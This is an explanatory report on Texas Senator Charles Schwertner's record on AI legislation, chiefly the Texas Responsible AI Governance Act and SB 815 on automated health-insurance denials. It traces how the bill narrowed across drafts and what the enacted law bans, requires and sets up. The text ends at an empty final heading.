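# Texas Senator Charles Schwertner and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act

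## Who is Charles Schwertner, and what is his own record on AI?

Charles Schwertner is a Republican state senator from Georgetown, Texas, an orthopedic surgeon, and the chair of the Texas Senate's Business and Commerce Committee. In 2025 he carried House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act ("the Act", or TRAIGA), through the Senate. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione wrote the Act, so Schwertner's role in passing it is fairly weak evidence of his own views. The report his committee wrote just before the 2025 session and two AI bills he filed under his own name are better evidence.

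### Career

Schwertner studied at the University of Texas at Austin and earned a medical degree from the University of Texas Medical Branch. He won a Texas House seat in 2010 and served one term, starting in January 2011. He won the Senate seat for District 5 in 2012 and took office in January 2013. From May 2023 to January 2025 he was president pro tempore, the senator colleagues choose to preside when the lieutenant governor is away.

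His best-known legislation has little to do with AI. After the blackouts of February 2021 he passed Senate Bill 3, which required power companies to prepare their plants for winter, and in 2025 he passed Senate Bill 21, which set up a state bitcoin reserve. His committee spends much of its time on electricity and insurance, and AI came before it partly through those subjects.

### How a Texas bill becomes law

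The Texas Legislature meets in regular session every second year, for 140 days beginning in January, and any bill unfinished by the last day fails. The member who files a bill is its author. The presiding officer sends the bill to a committee. In the Senate, that officer is the lieutenant governor, whom voters elect statewide. The committee hears witnesses and votes. It can pass along the text it received or write a committee substitute, a new version that replaces it. If the full chamber approves the bill, it goes to a committee in the other chamber and repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must accept the changes or negotiate a compromise. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature.

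Schwertner was both the Act's Senate sponsor and the chair of the committee that considered it. A committee chair chooses which bills get a hearing and when they come to a vote, and can leave a bill off the agenda if he dislikes it. A House bill also needs a Senate sponsor, who presents it to the committee, asks the full Senate to take it up, answers questions, and decides which amendments to accept or fight. Schwertner had done that job before, for instance on the 2021 law that lets people who may legally own a handgun carry it without a permit.

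### The committee's 2024 report on AI

Between sessions, the lieutenant governor gives Senate committees subjects to study, known as interim charges. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick gave Schwertner's committee nine for 2024, including one on AI. Patrick asked for recommendations on "a responsible regulatory framework for AI development", including data privacy, consumer protection and compliance. He also asked for proposals to protect the state's radio, television, music and film industries from unauthorized use by AI.

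The Texas Senate Committee on Business & Commerce held its AI hearing on August 27, 2024. Schwertner presided for most of the meeting, which ran from 9:00 a.m. to 12:58 p.m. and also covered a state fund for power plants, according to the committee's *Minutes* (2024).

The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (December 20, 2024) summarizes what the members heard. The Texas Workforce Commission described a chatbot that answers questions about unemployment benefits and discussed the risk of bias in AI-driven decisions. The state's insurance department testified that 70 percent of insurers were actively exploring AI in homeowners' insurance. Members warned against relying too heavily on models that might discriminate unfairly in prices and coverage. Healthcare witnesses wanted AI tools to meet the same standards of accountability as medical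 professionals, with physicians retaining oversight. Music representatives asked for protection against copying an artist's voice and likeness.

The members concluded that Texas "must pursue comprehensive model legislation" that would not stifle innovation. They made seven recommendations to the Legislature:

- Create an ethical code of conduct for state agencies, and have the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, set standards for certifying the AI systems in agency contracts.
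- Make every agency publish a report every two years on the AI systems it uses, including their data inputs and decision-making processes.
- Require deployers, meaning those who put an AI system into use, to disclose when and how they use it.
- Require bias audits of all AI algorithms in critical sectors such as healthcare, financial services, employment and insurance, possibly with public results.
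- Let people appeal an AI-driven decision that affects them and ask for a human review.
- Define the roles of developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, so that it is clear who is liable for harm.
- Strengthen protections for people in the entertainment industries against unauthorized commercial use of their identities.

The audits and the right to human review would have placed real burdens on private companies, which is notable from a committee with a Republican majority. But all eleven members signed the report, including three Democrats, so it is decent evidence of what Schwertner would endorse as chair but much weaker evidence of what he would have written alone.

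### SB 815: automated denials of health care

On January 16, 2025, less than a month after the report, Schwertner filed Senate Bill 815. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists him as the bill's author, and Senator Molly Cook, a Houston Democrat, later joined him. The bill concerns utilization review, in which a health plan or its contractor decides whether care is medically necessary. A finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental is called an "adverse determination" and usually means the plan will not pay.

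Schwertner told the Austin television station KXAN in a statement that AI had "enormous potential" in healthcare, but that he did not want it making "critical, sometimes life-saving decisions" about a patient, according to NewsNation's *Texas legislation considers AI rules for health insurance claims*. He argued that algorithms alone could not grasp what is particular to each patient. The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's analysis also raises the concern that companies might design algorithms to put insurers' interests ahead of patients'. It acknowledges that there was little data on how insurers used AI or how accurate it was.

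Insurers replied that Texas had already solved the problem. In a February 27 letter to Schwertner's committee, the Texas Association of Health Plans (2025), whose members cover more than 20 million Texans, pointed to safeguards in existing law. In a one-page brief, the association argued that SB 815 merely "reapplies" old protections, since only a licensed Texas doctor could find care medically unnecessary. The state's insurance department largely agreed, telling KXAN that it knew of no plan using AI to deny claims and that doing so would clearly break existing rules.

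That is a good objection to the ban but a weaker one to the rest of the bill. A regulator may be unaware of a practice because nobody is doing it, or because the regulator has no easy way to check. In his statement of intent, Schwertner argued that the department lacked clear authority to monitor compliance, and his bill gave it the power to audit.

Senator Lois Kolkhorst, another conservative Republican on the committee, had a different complaint, which The Texas Tribune (2025) described on its March 4 podcast. At a committee hearing the week before, Schwertner contended that insurers were "deploying AI that is focused on their bottom line". Kolkhorst answered that the bill could cost the state billions of dollars, because programs such as Medicaid, the public health plan for people on low incomes, might use AI to find fraud and inefficiency.

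The central rule in Schwertner's *S.B. No. 815* changed twice in the Legislature. As filed, the bill would have stopped reviewers from using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Becker's noted in *Texas bill takes aim at AI-based coverage denials* that a similar California law had taken effect on January 1. Such a rule lets software do much of the review work, provided that a clinician makes the decision.

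The committee substitute of March 13 was far stricter. *S.B. No. 815* (Schwertner and Cook, 2025) would now have barred automated systems from even suggesting or assisting with a denial. Only a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty could have refused care that a physician had ordered. Health plans would also have had to tell patients whether they had used AI at all in handling their claims. The substitute exempted fraud detection, which met part of Kolkhorst's objection. The committee approved it 9 to 2, with Kolkhorst and César Blanco, a Democrat, voting no, according to the vote sheet with Schwertner and Cook's *C.S.S.B. No. 815*.

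The final law falls between the two. It bars reviewers from leaving an adverse determination "wholly or partly" to an automated decision system, and it lets the insurance commissioner inspect their use of such systems at any time. It still allows the systems to be used for administrative support and fraud detection. It drops the disclosure duty, the new specialty requirement, and the words about suggesting or assisting.

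Suppose software flags a claim as doubtful and a doctor then denies it. Under the committee substitute, that would plainly have been illegal. Under the final law, its legality depends on whether the software "partly" made the decision, which is hard to tell when a busy doctor nearly always agrees with the flag. The statement of intent doesn't settle this, because the Senate Research Center reprinted the original statement, with its "sole basis" wording, alongside the final text.

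The Senate passed SB 815 on March 26 by 30 votes to 0, with one senator present but not voting, and the House followed on May 24 by 116 to 13. The official certificates record no Senate vote on House changes, which suggests that senators made the cuts before they voted. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, dates enactment to June 20. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, and covers reviews for health plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026. SB 815 is the clearest case in Schwertner's record on AI of a rule that he chose, argued for and got passed.

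### SB 2966: a framework and a one-dollar penalty

Schwertner's other AI bill of 2025, *S.B. No. 2966*, is much odder. It proposed a single duty for private companies, with a maximum penalty of one dollar. Any company using AI to make a consequential decision, one with a "material, legal, or similarly significant effect on a consumer", would have to set up a framework to govern the system and protect consumers.

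The bill does not define "framework", so a company could presumably have complied with a one-page statement of good intentions. It does not require an audit, notice to the consumer or an appeal, although Schwertner's committee had recommended all three a few months earlier. It also does not say who would enforce the duty. Even the penalty may not apply, because it covers a company that violates "this section", and the duty to set up a framework is in the section before it.

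The bill may be a placeholder, with minimal text that Schwertner meant to fill in later. The one-dollar penalty suggests this, but nothing in the wording confirms it. He may also have meant the bill as written, requiring companies to adopt some policy and leaving the contents to them. Either way, the bill shows that he was willing to apply an AI law to private companies' decisions in every industry, but it shows very little about what he wanted that law to require.

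SB 2966 almost certainly died with the 2025 session. In *2026 Interim Legislative Charges*, Patrick (2026) told the committee to monitor recent laws it had handled. His list includes the Act, SB 815, and SB 1964, which covers government agencies' use of AI, but it does not include SB 2966.

### The committee's work in 2026

That monitoring assignment, dated March 27, 2026, is the main AI task the committee has received since the Act took effect. In a first round of charges in January, Patrick had given it only one subject, the security of the electric grid's supply chain. Under the March charge, the committee is to recommend any legislation needed to improve the three AI laws or finish putting them into practice. A broader study of how AI will affect the Texas workforce went to the Economic Development Committee.

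Schwertner's committee also has to study the growth of data centers, including their effects on landowners and water supplies. In its 2024 report, the committee had already cited a forecast that peak electricity demand on the state's main grid would rise from 85 gigawatts to 150 by 2030, partly because of AI data centers.

The Texas Senate Committee on Business & Commerce's *Minutes* (2026) show that Schwertner chaired a meeting of nearly seven hours on June 24, 2026, about property insurance, financial technology and broadband. AI was not on the agenda. All the remarks on AI that can be firmly attributed to him date from the 2025 session. If the committee follows its 2024 timetable, it would publish its findings on the three laws in late December.

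It is unclear whether Schwertner will still be chair when the Legislature meets in January 2027. He won the 2026 Republican primary for his seat with 74.7 percent of the vote, according to Branch Politics' *Texas State Senator, District 5, Republican Primary*, but the nomination guarantees neither the seat nor the chair. Under the Senate's current rules, the lieutenant governor appoints committee chairs, and the next lieutenant governor, Vikki Goodwin, is a Democrat. According to Rivera-Ramos (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin’s powers as Texas lieutenant governor, explained*, the office's biggest powers come from those rules, which the 19–12 Republican majority could rewrite. Serrano (2026), in *GOP state senators may try to rein in Texas lieutenant governor’s power*, also found that Republican senators could weaken the office significantly. If they take away Goodwin's power to appoint chairs, Schwertner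 presumably has a better chance of keeping the committee.

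## How did a broad AI bill become the narrower one that Schwertner carried?

Capriglione, the bill's author, had already made the biggest cuts when he filed HB 149, which became the Act, on March 14, 2025. That was nearly six weeks before the bill reached the Senate, and Schwertner had little to do with those cuts. The House then trimmed the bill further. The Senate made smaller changes, and only three floor amendments are in Schwertner's name.

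### Four versions of the bill

Capriglione's first draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* circulated in October 2024, and he filed a revised version as HB 1709. Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149) including design requirements* (2025) lists its introduction date as December 23, three days after the date on the AI report by Schwertner's committee. HB 1709 never received a House committee hearing. Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which kept the name but dropped most of the contents.

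| | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All but small businesses | All but small businesses | Any size | Any size |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | No | No |
| Who must disclose AI use to consumers | Companies with high-risk systems | Companies with high-risk systems | Government agencies | Government agencies and health care providers |
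| Records of training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who could sue | Attorney general; consumers, over prohibited uses | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Consumer's right to appeal an AI decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine for an ordinary uncorrected violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $10,000–$12,000 | $10,000–$12,000 |

The first two versions focused on high-risk AI systems, those that play a large enough part in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The 2024 draft set a low threshold, covering any system that was a "contributing factor", including one that a company meant to consider alongside other criteria. Read literally, that includes a score that a manager looks at only briefly before deciding.

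HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, replaced this with a "substantial factor" test. The company had to consider the system's output, and the output had to be likely to alter the outcome and weigh more heavily than any other factor. A company that gave an AI score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent would not have met the test.

Developers and deployers that met the test had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system. Developers had to give deployers a written report on a system's limitations, performance and discrimination risks, and keep detailed records of the data they used to train generative AI. Deployers had to complete impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks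 and safeguards. Both had to adopt a risk management policy and, if a high-risk system interacted with consumers, tell them its purpose and which factors it would use.

HB 1709 softened several of these rules. It no longer required deployers to assign trained people to oversee consequential decisions, and it no longer banned AI that infers a person's emotions without consent. It also dropped the 2024 draft's fairly modest private right of action, which let consumers sue over a prohibited use, such as social scoring or subliminal manipulation, and win a court order and legal fees but not damages. Under that draft, consumers could not sue merely because a company had skipped an impact assessment.

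But HB 1709, the first revision, also raised the fines. The minimum for an ordinary uncorrected violation rose tenfold, and fines for prohibited uses doubled to between $80,000 and $200,000.

The bill narrowed most in March, when Capriglione filed HB 149, which ran to 26 pages against 44 for HB 1709. He removed the high-risk category and every duty that depended on it. For private companies, the new bill was mostly a list of prohibited uses, most of which required intent. The bans on social scoring and on identifying people from biometric data now applied only to government. The cure period, the time an accused company has to correct a violation, doubled from 30 days to 60.

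Two changes in the filed bill broadened it. Capriglione dropped the exemption for small businesses, so the new bill covered more companies, though it required much less of them. He also added a ban on political viewpoint discrimination, which would have stopped online platforms from using AI to remove or demote users for their political speech.

The March rewrite kept the consumer's right to appeal, but the House committee's April substitute left it out. The substitute also expressly barred private suits and exempted insurers from the discrimination ban if they were already subject to insurance laws on unfair practices. All of this happened before the bill reached Schwertner.

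### The same employer under HB 1709 and the Act

Suppose a private employer in Texas with several thousand workers buys software that scores job applicants and automatically rejects the lower half. Nobody at the company wants to discriminate, but the software rejects women far more often than equally qualified men.

HB 1709 listed employment among its consequential decisions, and software that rejects applicants by itself would surely have been a substantial factor in one. The vendor would have had to warn the employer of known discrimination risks. The employer would have needed a risk management policy before using the software, then an impact assessment every year. If applicants dealt with the software directly, the employer would have had to tell them so and explain which factors the software used. If the employer learned that the software had caused unlawful discrimination, it would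 have had to notify the authorities and the people affected. A rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation and appealed, if not getting the job counted as harm to her "health, safety, or fundamental rights".

However, HB 1709 defined a consequential decision by its effect on a "consumer", and its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an "employment context". An employer's lawyer could have argued that a job applicant was not a consumer, so none of these protections applied. A court might well have rejected that reading because it would have made the bill's mention of employment nearly pointless. The 2024 draft had avoided this drafting flaw by defining a consumer as a Texas resident.

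The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), which is the Senate committee text with Schwertner's three amendments, lets the employer use the same software without assessing it, telling applicants about it or hearing appeals. The employer breaks the discrimination rule only if it uses the software with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The gap between men and women does not prove that intent by itself, so the attorney general would need other evidence, such as emails in which managers said what they wanted the software to do. Other employment laws still apply, and some can cover unintentional discrimination.

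The rejected applicant cannot sue under the Act, and she may not be able to use its complaint system. The Act requires the attorney general to set up a website where a "consumer" can complain, but that term still excludes people acting in an employment context. The attorney general's power to demand documents begins with a complaint through that website. In an investigation, the attorney general could ask for any metrics the employer used to evaluate the software, but an employer that had never compared rejection rates for men and women would have no such comparison to hand over.

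For a very small employer, the comparison comes out differently. HB 1709 would have exempted it altogether, while the Act covers it.

### Who wanted a narrower bill?

HB 1709 met "aggressive pushback from the tech industry and free-market groups", according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). The timing suggests that this pressure led Capriglione to rewrite the bill, but it does not show which objections persuaded him.

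The Texas Civil Justice League, which had criticized the bill since the first draft, worried that businesses would face compliance costs, penalties that could accumulate, and enforcement by an elected attorney general through "one-off lawsuits" instead of published rules. It found the later text much more specific than the original, especially on discrimination, and was pleased that the bill did not let private citizens sue. But it still thought the version that left Schwertner's committee exposed businesses to too much risk.

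Another argument was that strict rules would drive companies away. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, strongly supported HB 149 at the Senate hearing and contrasted Texas with states that had legislated too fast. In those states, "we're seeing business leave", Dunmoyer said, according to the news site Texas Scorecard.

The best-known critic was Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee and later backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Privacy Daily's *Texas Senate Passes Responsible AI Governance Measure* reported that Cruz called the original version "heavy-handed" in a statement on April 7, 2025. But Capriglione had already dropped the duties on high-risk systems in March, and a House committee had approved a substitute for HB 149 five days before Cruz's statement. His criticism therefore cannot explain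 the cuts. At most, it may have discouraged legislators from restoring those duties.

Capriglione gave his main defense to Texas Scorecard after the governor signed the Act, and it was not a direct reply to Cruz. He said the law avoided "over-regulating the technical inputs of artificial intelligence" and focused on what AI systems "can and cannot do". This fairly describes how the Act differs from his earlier bill, HB 1709, which had regulated those inputs at length, including records of training data. He also came close to conceding the critics' point about that bill.

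### Schwertner's committee

The Senate received HB 149 on April 24, 2025, and sent it to Schwertner's committee the same day. The committee heard testimony on May 1, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025).

Schwertner introduced the bill at that hearing. Texas Scorecard reported that he said it aimed to protect "individual rights and privacy" while encouraging "the safe advancement of AI technology in Texas". The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's analysis of the bill has nearly the same words, so the remark is weak evidence of what he personally thought about AI.

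He also told the committee, accurately, that the bill gave the attorney general "the authority to investigate suspected violations", to seek civil penalties, and to ask a court to stop a violation. He did not explain in these remarks why only the attorney general should have that power, a choice the House committee had already written into the bill.

The committee left the bill pending on May 1. On May 20 all eleven members voted for a committee substitute, which the committee reported to the full Senate the next day. The substitute names Senator Campbell as its author, not Schwertner. Schwertner presumably accepted its contents, since he chaired the committee, sponsored the bill and voted for the substitute.

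The substitute differs from the House committee's April text in several ways:

- It treats a federally insured bank as complying with the discrimination ban if the bank complies with all state and federal banking laws.
- It requires health care providers to tell patients about AI used in their care by the first day of treatment, except in emergencies. The April text had only allowed notice of such systems in the forms that patients sign.
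- It replaces the ban on political viewpoint discrimination with a ban on AI whose "sole intent" is to impair constitutional rights.
- It bans intentionally making or distributing chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations.
- It no longer requires a company that corrects a violation to notify the state's new AI council and, where feasible, the consumer who complained.

Some of the new language may be Capriglione's rather than the Senate's, since he amended the bill on the House floor on April 22 and again on April 23. Nothing in the text connects the health care rule to Schwertner, although he is a surgeon who had just fought over AI in insurance.

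The Texas Civil Justice League described the exemptions for insurers and banks as the most significant changes by the Senate committee. It was wrong about insurers, since the House committee had already exempted them in April. It may well be right that the Senate committee added the bank exemption, which is absent from the April text.

It is harder to tell who removed the ban on political viewpoint discrimination. In its report on the May 1 hearing, Texas Scorecard said the ban was already gone, but it said the same of the ban on government social scoring, which was still in the bill. The League mistakenly listed the viewpoint ban as part of the bill after the committee had approved a text without it.

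### Schwertner's amendments and the final votes

Schwertner brought the bill to the Senate floor on May 23, withdrew it, and brought it back after the Senate dealt with two other bills. He then offered three amendments, and senators adopted each without objection, according to the Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025).

Schwertner's first amendment to the bill provides that the new ban on AI meant to impair constitutional rights does not "create or expand" any right under the US Constitution. This partly addresses the League's worry that if an employer's software screened out an applicant because of the groups she belonged to, the attorney general would treat this as a violation of her First Amendment rights. The First Amendment generally restrains governments, not private employers, and Schwertner's amendment makes it harder to argue that the Act changed that. He did not change the discrimination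 rule's broad definition of a "protected class", which had also troubled the League.

The second amendment excluded hospital districts and public universities from the definition of a "governmental entity". The Act uses that term in its bans on social scoring and biometric identification, so a public university is exempt from both. It may still have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, because the disclosure rule applies to a "governmental agency", a term the Act does not define. Most of the other bans apply to any "person". TCAI's *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025) therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the bill's requirements would not cover these institutions at all.

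The third amendment has attracted less notice but could matter more. It excuses a state agency from any duty to act under the law in a year when the Legislature has not specifically funded that duty. The agency must then report the missing funding and estimate the cost in its next budget request. An agency without such funding could perhaps delay even a simple disclosure, although it can use other money if it has any.

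None of the three amendments restored the bias audits, the disclosure by private deployers or the right to appeal that Schwertner's committee had recommended five months earlier.

On the Senate floor, Schwertner described the bill as an "outcomes-based approach to the regulation of AI". According to Privacy Daily, he said it focused on "clearly-defined harms" and gave companies "flexibility to innovate" around them. He meant that the state would forbid certain harms and let companies decide how to build their systems. HB 1709, by contrast, would have required assessments, policies and records whether or not anyone came to harm.

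The label is only partly accurate. "Intent-based" would better describe much of the Act, because its main bans on private companies depend on intent. In the hiring example, qualified women lose jobs because of faulty software, and the Act does not forbid that outcome unless the employer intended it.

Every senator, including Schwertner, voted for the bill. The Texas Senate's official journal records a vote of 31 to 0, both on passage and on the motion to take the final vote that day. Privacy Daily incorrectly reported the vote as 30 to 1.

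The House had passed its own version on April 23 by 146 to 3. On May 30 it accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17, according to LegiScan, so the Senate committee's text and all three of Schwertner's amendments went to the governor unaltered. Opposition had grown since April, but the tally does not show which changes the new opponents disliked.

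## What does the Act forbid, require and set up?

The Act bans certain uses of AI, makes government agencies and health care providers disclose when they use it, and creates a regulatory sandbox and an advisory council. Many of the banned uses were already illegal, and for those the Act mainly adds new penalties and a new way for the attorney general to investigate.

### Rules for government

As enacted, the Act requires a government agency that offers an AI system meant to interact with consumers to tell each consumer that they are dealing with AI. The agency must do this before or at the time of the interaction, even if it would be obvious to a reasonable person. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it cannot use a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users. The agency may provide the notice through a link to a separate web page, though many people will presumably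 never open it.

Health care providers, including private ones, must give patients the same notice when they use AI "in relation to" a service or treatment. The notice is supposed to inform patients that they are "interacting with" AI, which describes a chatbot better than software that reads X-rays. A cautious clinic would probably disclose its use of both.

The ban on social scoring applies only to government. A governmental entity may not use AI to judge people by their behavior or personal characteristics with the intent of giving them a social score, if the score could lead to unfair treatment or violate their rights. Treatment is unfair if it is out of proportion to the behavior or occurs in a social context unrelated to the behavior. For example, a city could not use AI to rate residents on their social media posts and then move those with low ratings down the waiting list for public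 housing.

The limit on biometric identification also applies only to government. A governmental entity may not use AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without the person's consent. The ban applies only if gathering the material would violate a right the person already has. The Act's definition of biometric data also excludes photographs, video, audio recordings and any data generated from them, so police who used AI to match a face from a security camera would not be using "biometric data" under the Act.

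Schwertner's second floor amendment exempts public universities and hospital districts from both rules. A campus police department could use AI to identify students without breaking the Act's limit on government, although other laws might still forbid it.

A separate 2025 law by Senator Tan Parker, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, is much more demanding. It covers AI systems that decide a person's access to government services or are a "controlling factor" in those decisions. State agencies or their vendors must assess each system's limitations and risk of unlawful harm, but the assessments are confidential. State agencies and local governments must post a standard notice about these systems and adopt a code of ethics written by the Department of Information Resources. An agency can void a vendor's contract if the vendor breaks the rules and fails to fix the problem after two notices.

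SB 1964 therefore keeps a version of the impact assessments for government, though Capriglione dropped them for private companies. It also carries out part of the first recommendation in the 2024 report by Schwertner's committee, which asked for an ethical code for state agencies. Its chatbot disclosure rule is slightly weaker than the Act's, because a state agency doesn't have to disclose AI that a reasonable person would recognize as AI. An agency subject to both laws must follow the stricter rule.

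### Rules for everyone

Five bans apply to companies and individuals of any size, and all of them depend on intent.

| Use of AI | Intent required |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Developing or deploying the system in a way that "intentionally aims" to do this |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Intent to discriminate |
| Impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution | "Sole intent" |
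| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | "Sole intent" |
| Holding sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Intentionally developing or distributing such a system |

These requirements leave a lot of harm uncovered. If a developer trains a chatbot carelessly and it encourages a suicidal teenager to hurt himself, the developer has probably not broken the first rule, because nobody intended that result.

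"Sole intent" is even harder to prove. A developer would break the ban on child sexual abuse material if its app had no other purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose image generator would not break it merely because some users made such images. Those users could still face criminal charges, because the ban refers to offenses already in the Texas Penal Code.

The same standard makes the ban on impairing constitutional rights very narrow. A system with one other genuine purpose, such as filtering spam, would seem to fall outside the ban.

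The enacted text has no rule protecting access to political content, although some accounts of the Act say it has one. Only earlier versions banned political viewpoint discrimination, and the word "political" now appears only in "political subdivision", which means a local government. A social media company that uses AI to remove political posts is therefore very unlikely to violate the Act.

The discrimination ban does not require sole intent, but unequal results alone do not prove a violation, as in the hiring example. Such results, which lawyers call a disparate impact, may have an innocent cause. For instance, a landlord's screening software might reject disabled applicants twice as often as others because it gives weight to steady employment and more of the disabled applicants have gaps in their work history.

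The numbers still count as evidence. The outcome is less clear if the landlord learns about the gap and keeps the software because it is cheap. The Act does not define intent, so a court would have to decide whether knowing about a result is the same as intending it.

Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, sees a conflict between the rule on disparate impact and the section that requires courts to construe the Act broadly. He expects the first case about biased results to force courts to reconcile them. The conflict is probably smaller than he suggests. The purposes courts must promote include the development of AI as well as protection from its risks, and a general instruction about purposes is a weak reason to ignore a specific rule about evidence.

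The Act also changes Texas's older biometric privacy law. That law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan, or record of hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose. Under the Act, a company cannot treat a photo's presence on the internet as consent unless the person in the photo made it public. If a man's friend posts a picture of him, for example, the post does not count as his consent to have his face geometry captured.

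But the Act also loosens the older law by exempting the use of biometric identifiers to train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify specific individuals. A company could therefore train an image generator on that man's face without his consent, but not a face-search engine. If a company collects biometric identifiers for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose, the older law's penalties and its rules on destroying the data apply. The Act also exempts AI that prevents fraud or protects security.

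### From complaint to penalty

The attorney general must run an online system for consumer complaints. After receiving a complaint, he can send the company a civil investigative demand, a formal order to provide information. He can ask about the AI system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards, and any metrics the company uses to evaluate it. The Act does not require companies to keep such records, but Driscoll advises them to, since a company without them would have only 60 days to prepare a defense.

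If the attorney general concludes that a company has broken the law, he must notify it in writing, identify the provisions violated and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if, during this cure period, the company corrects the violation and sends a written statement that it has done so, supplied supporting documents and made any necessary changes to its policies.

Otherwise he can ask a court to stop the violation and to impose these penalties:

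- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaching the written statement.
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable.
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The daily penalty can easily become the largest. For example, a company might set its tenant-screening software to reject applicants of one religion, ignore the attorney general's notice, and use the software for 30 days after the cure period ends. If a court treats this as one curable violation, the basic penalty is $10,000 to $12,000. The daily penalties add between $60,000 (30 × $2,000) and $1.2 million (30 × $40,000), for a total of $70,000 to $1,212,000. If the court considers the violation uncurable, the total is between $140,000 and $1.4 million.

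This calculation assumes that the court adds the daily penalties to the basic one and counts days from the end of the cure period. The Act does not specify either point, or how to count violations. One violation per system seems the more natural reading, because the ban covers developing or deploying a system. But if the company rejected 100 applicants and the court treated each rejection as a separate curable violation, the basic penalties alone would be $1 million to $1.2 million.

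If a court finds that a licensed professional violated the Act and the attorney general recommends sanctions, the licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

The Act gives companies several defenses. A developer is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, and the attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. A company is also not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, feedback from another person, or following state agencies' guidelines. The same is true if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

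Read literally, this defense does not require a company to fix the violation it discovers. A court might hesitate to excuse a company that found a violation and did nothing, but the company could argue that the text protects it. The defense is also hard to reconcile with bans that depend on intent, because a company rarely needs a test to learn its own intent. It would make more sense where executives discover that an employee secretly set up a system to discriminate.

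The enacted text gives every defendant a presumption of reasonable care, though Driscoll describes it as a reward for following the NIST framework or finding violations through testing. The presumption may not help defendants much, because the Act omits HB 1709's duty of reasonable care and has no general duty in its place. A company that follows the framework also gets a defense for violations it finds in an internal review, which is more useful than the presumption.

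The Act also overrides any local ordinance or rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". For example, Austin could not require private employers to audit AI hiring software. The wording is broad enough to cover a city's rules for its own employees, but the Legislature probably did not intend that, since SB 1964 requires local governments to adopt a code of ethics for AI.

### The sandbox

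The regulatory sandbox lets a company test an AI system without a license or other authorization that Texas law would normally require. Any person can apply. The Department of Information Resources must approve the test, and so must any state agency that would otherwise regulate the applicant. For example, a company testing AI that appraises houses would need approval from both the department and the agency that licenses appraisers.

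An applicant has to describe the system and its intended use, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. It must also prove that it complies with federal AI laws.

During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish a participant for violating a law that the program has waived. The Act does not list the laws that the program may waive, but all the bans and disclosure duties described above must stay in force. Federal law still applies, and the sandbox rules do not expressly stop an injured customer from suing under ordinary law.

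A test can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause, with no stated maximum. Participants must report every three months on the system's performance, its risks and user feedback. The department must report to the Legislature every year and include any changes to the law that it recommends. It can receive recommendations to remove a participant whose system poses an undue risk to the public or breaks a law that still applies.

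### The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council

The Council has seven members. The governor appoints three and chooses the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. Members must live in Texas and have expertise in a relevant field, such as AI, data privacy, ethics or public policy. They serve staggered four-year terms.

The Council mostly studies and advises. It must identify laws that hold back AI development, recommend improvements to the sandbox, publish a study of current AI regulation, and train state and local agencies. It must also look into whether technology companies unduly influence regulators and whether companies use AI to "censor competitors or users". This last inquiry is the closest the Act comes to the dropped rule on political viewpoints, but it leads only to findings and recommendations. The Council cannot issue binding rules or guidance,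 or override a state agency.

### Cost and staffing

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put the cost of the final bill at $24,937,448 through August 31, 2027. The bill did not provide any of that money, and Schwertner's third amendment excuses a state agency from any duty that the Legislature has not specifically funded.

Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* breaks down the slightly higher estimate of $25.06 million for an earlier version of the bill. The Department of Information Resources expected to hire eight people for the sandbox and the Council and spend $3 million a year on cloud computing, security audits and vendor support. The attorney general's office expected to hire 12 people for investigations and enforcement and spend $4.1 million in the first year on technology, including the complaint system. The estimate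 excluded income from penalties because the budget board could not predict it.

### What has happened since January 2026

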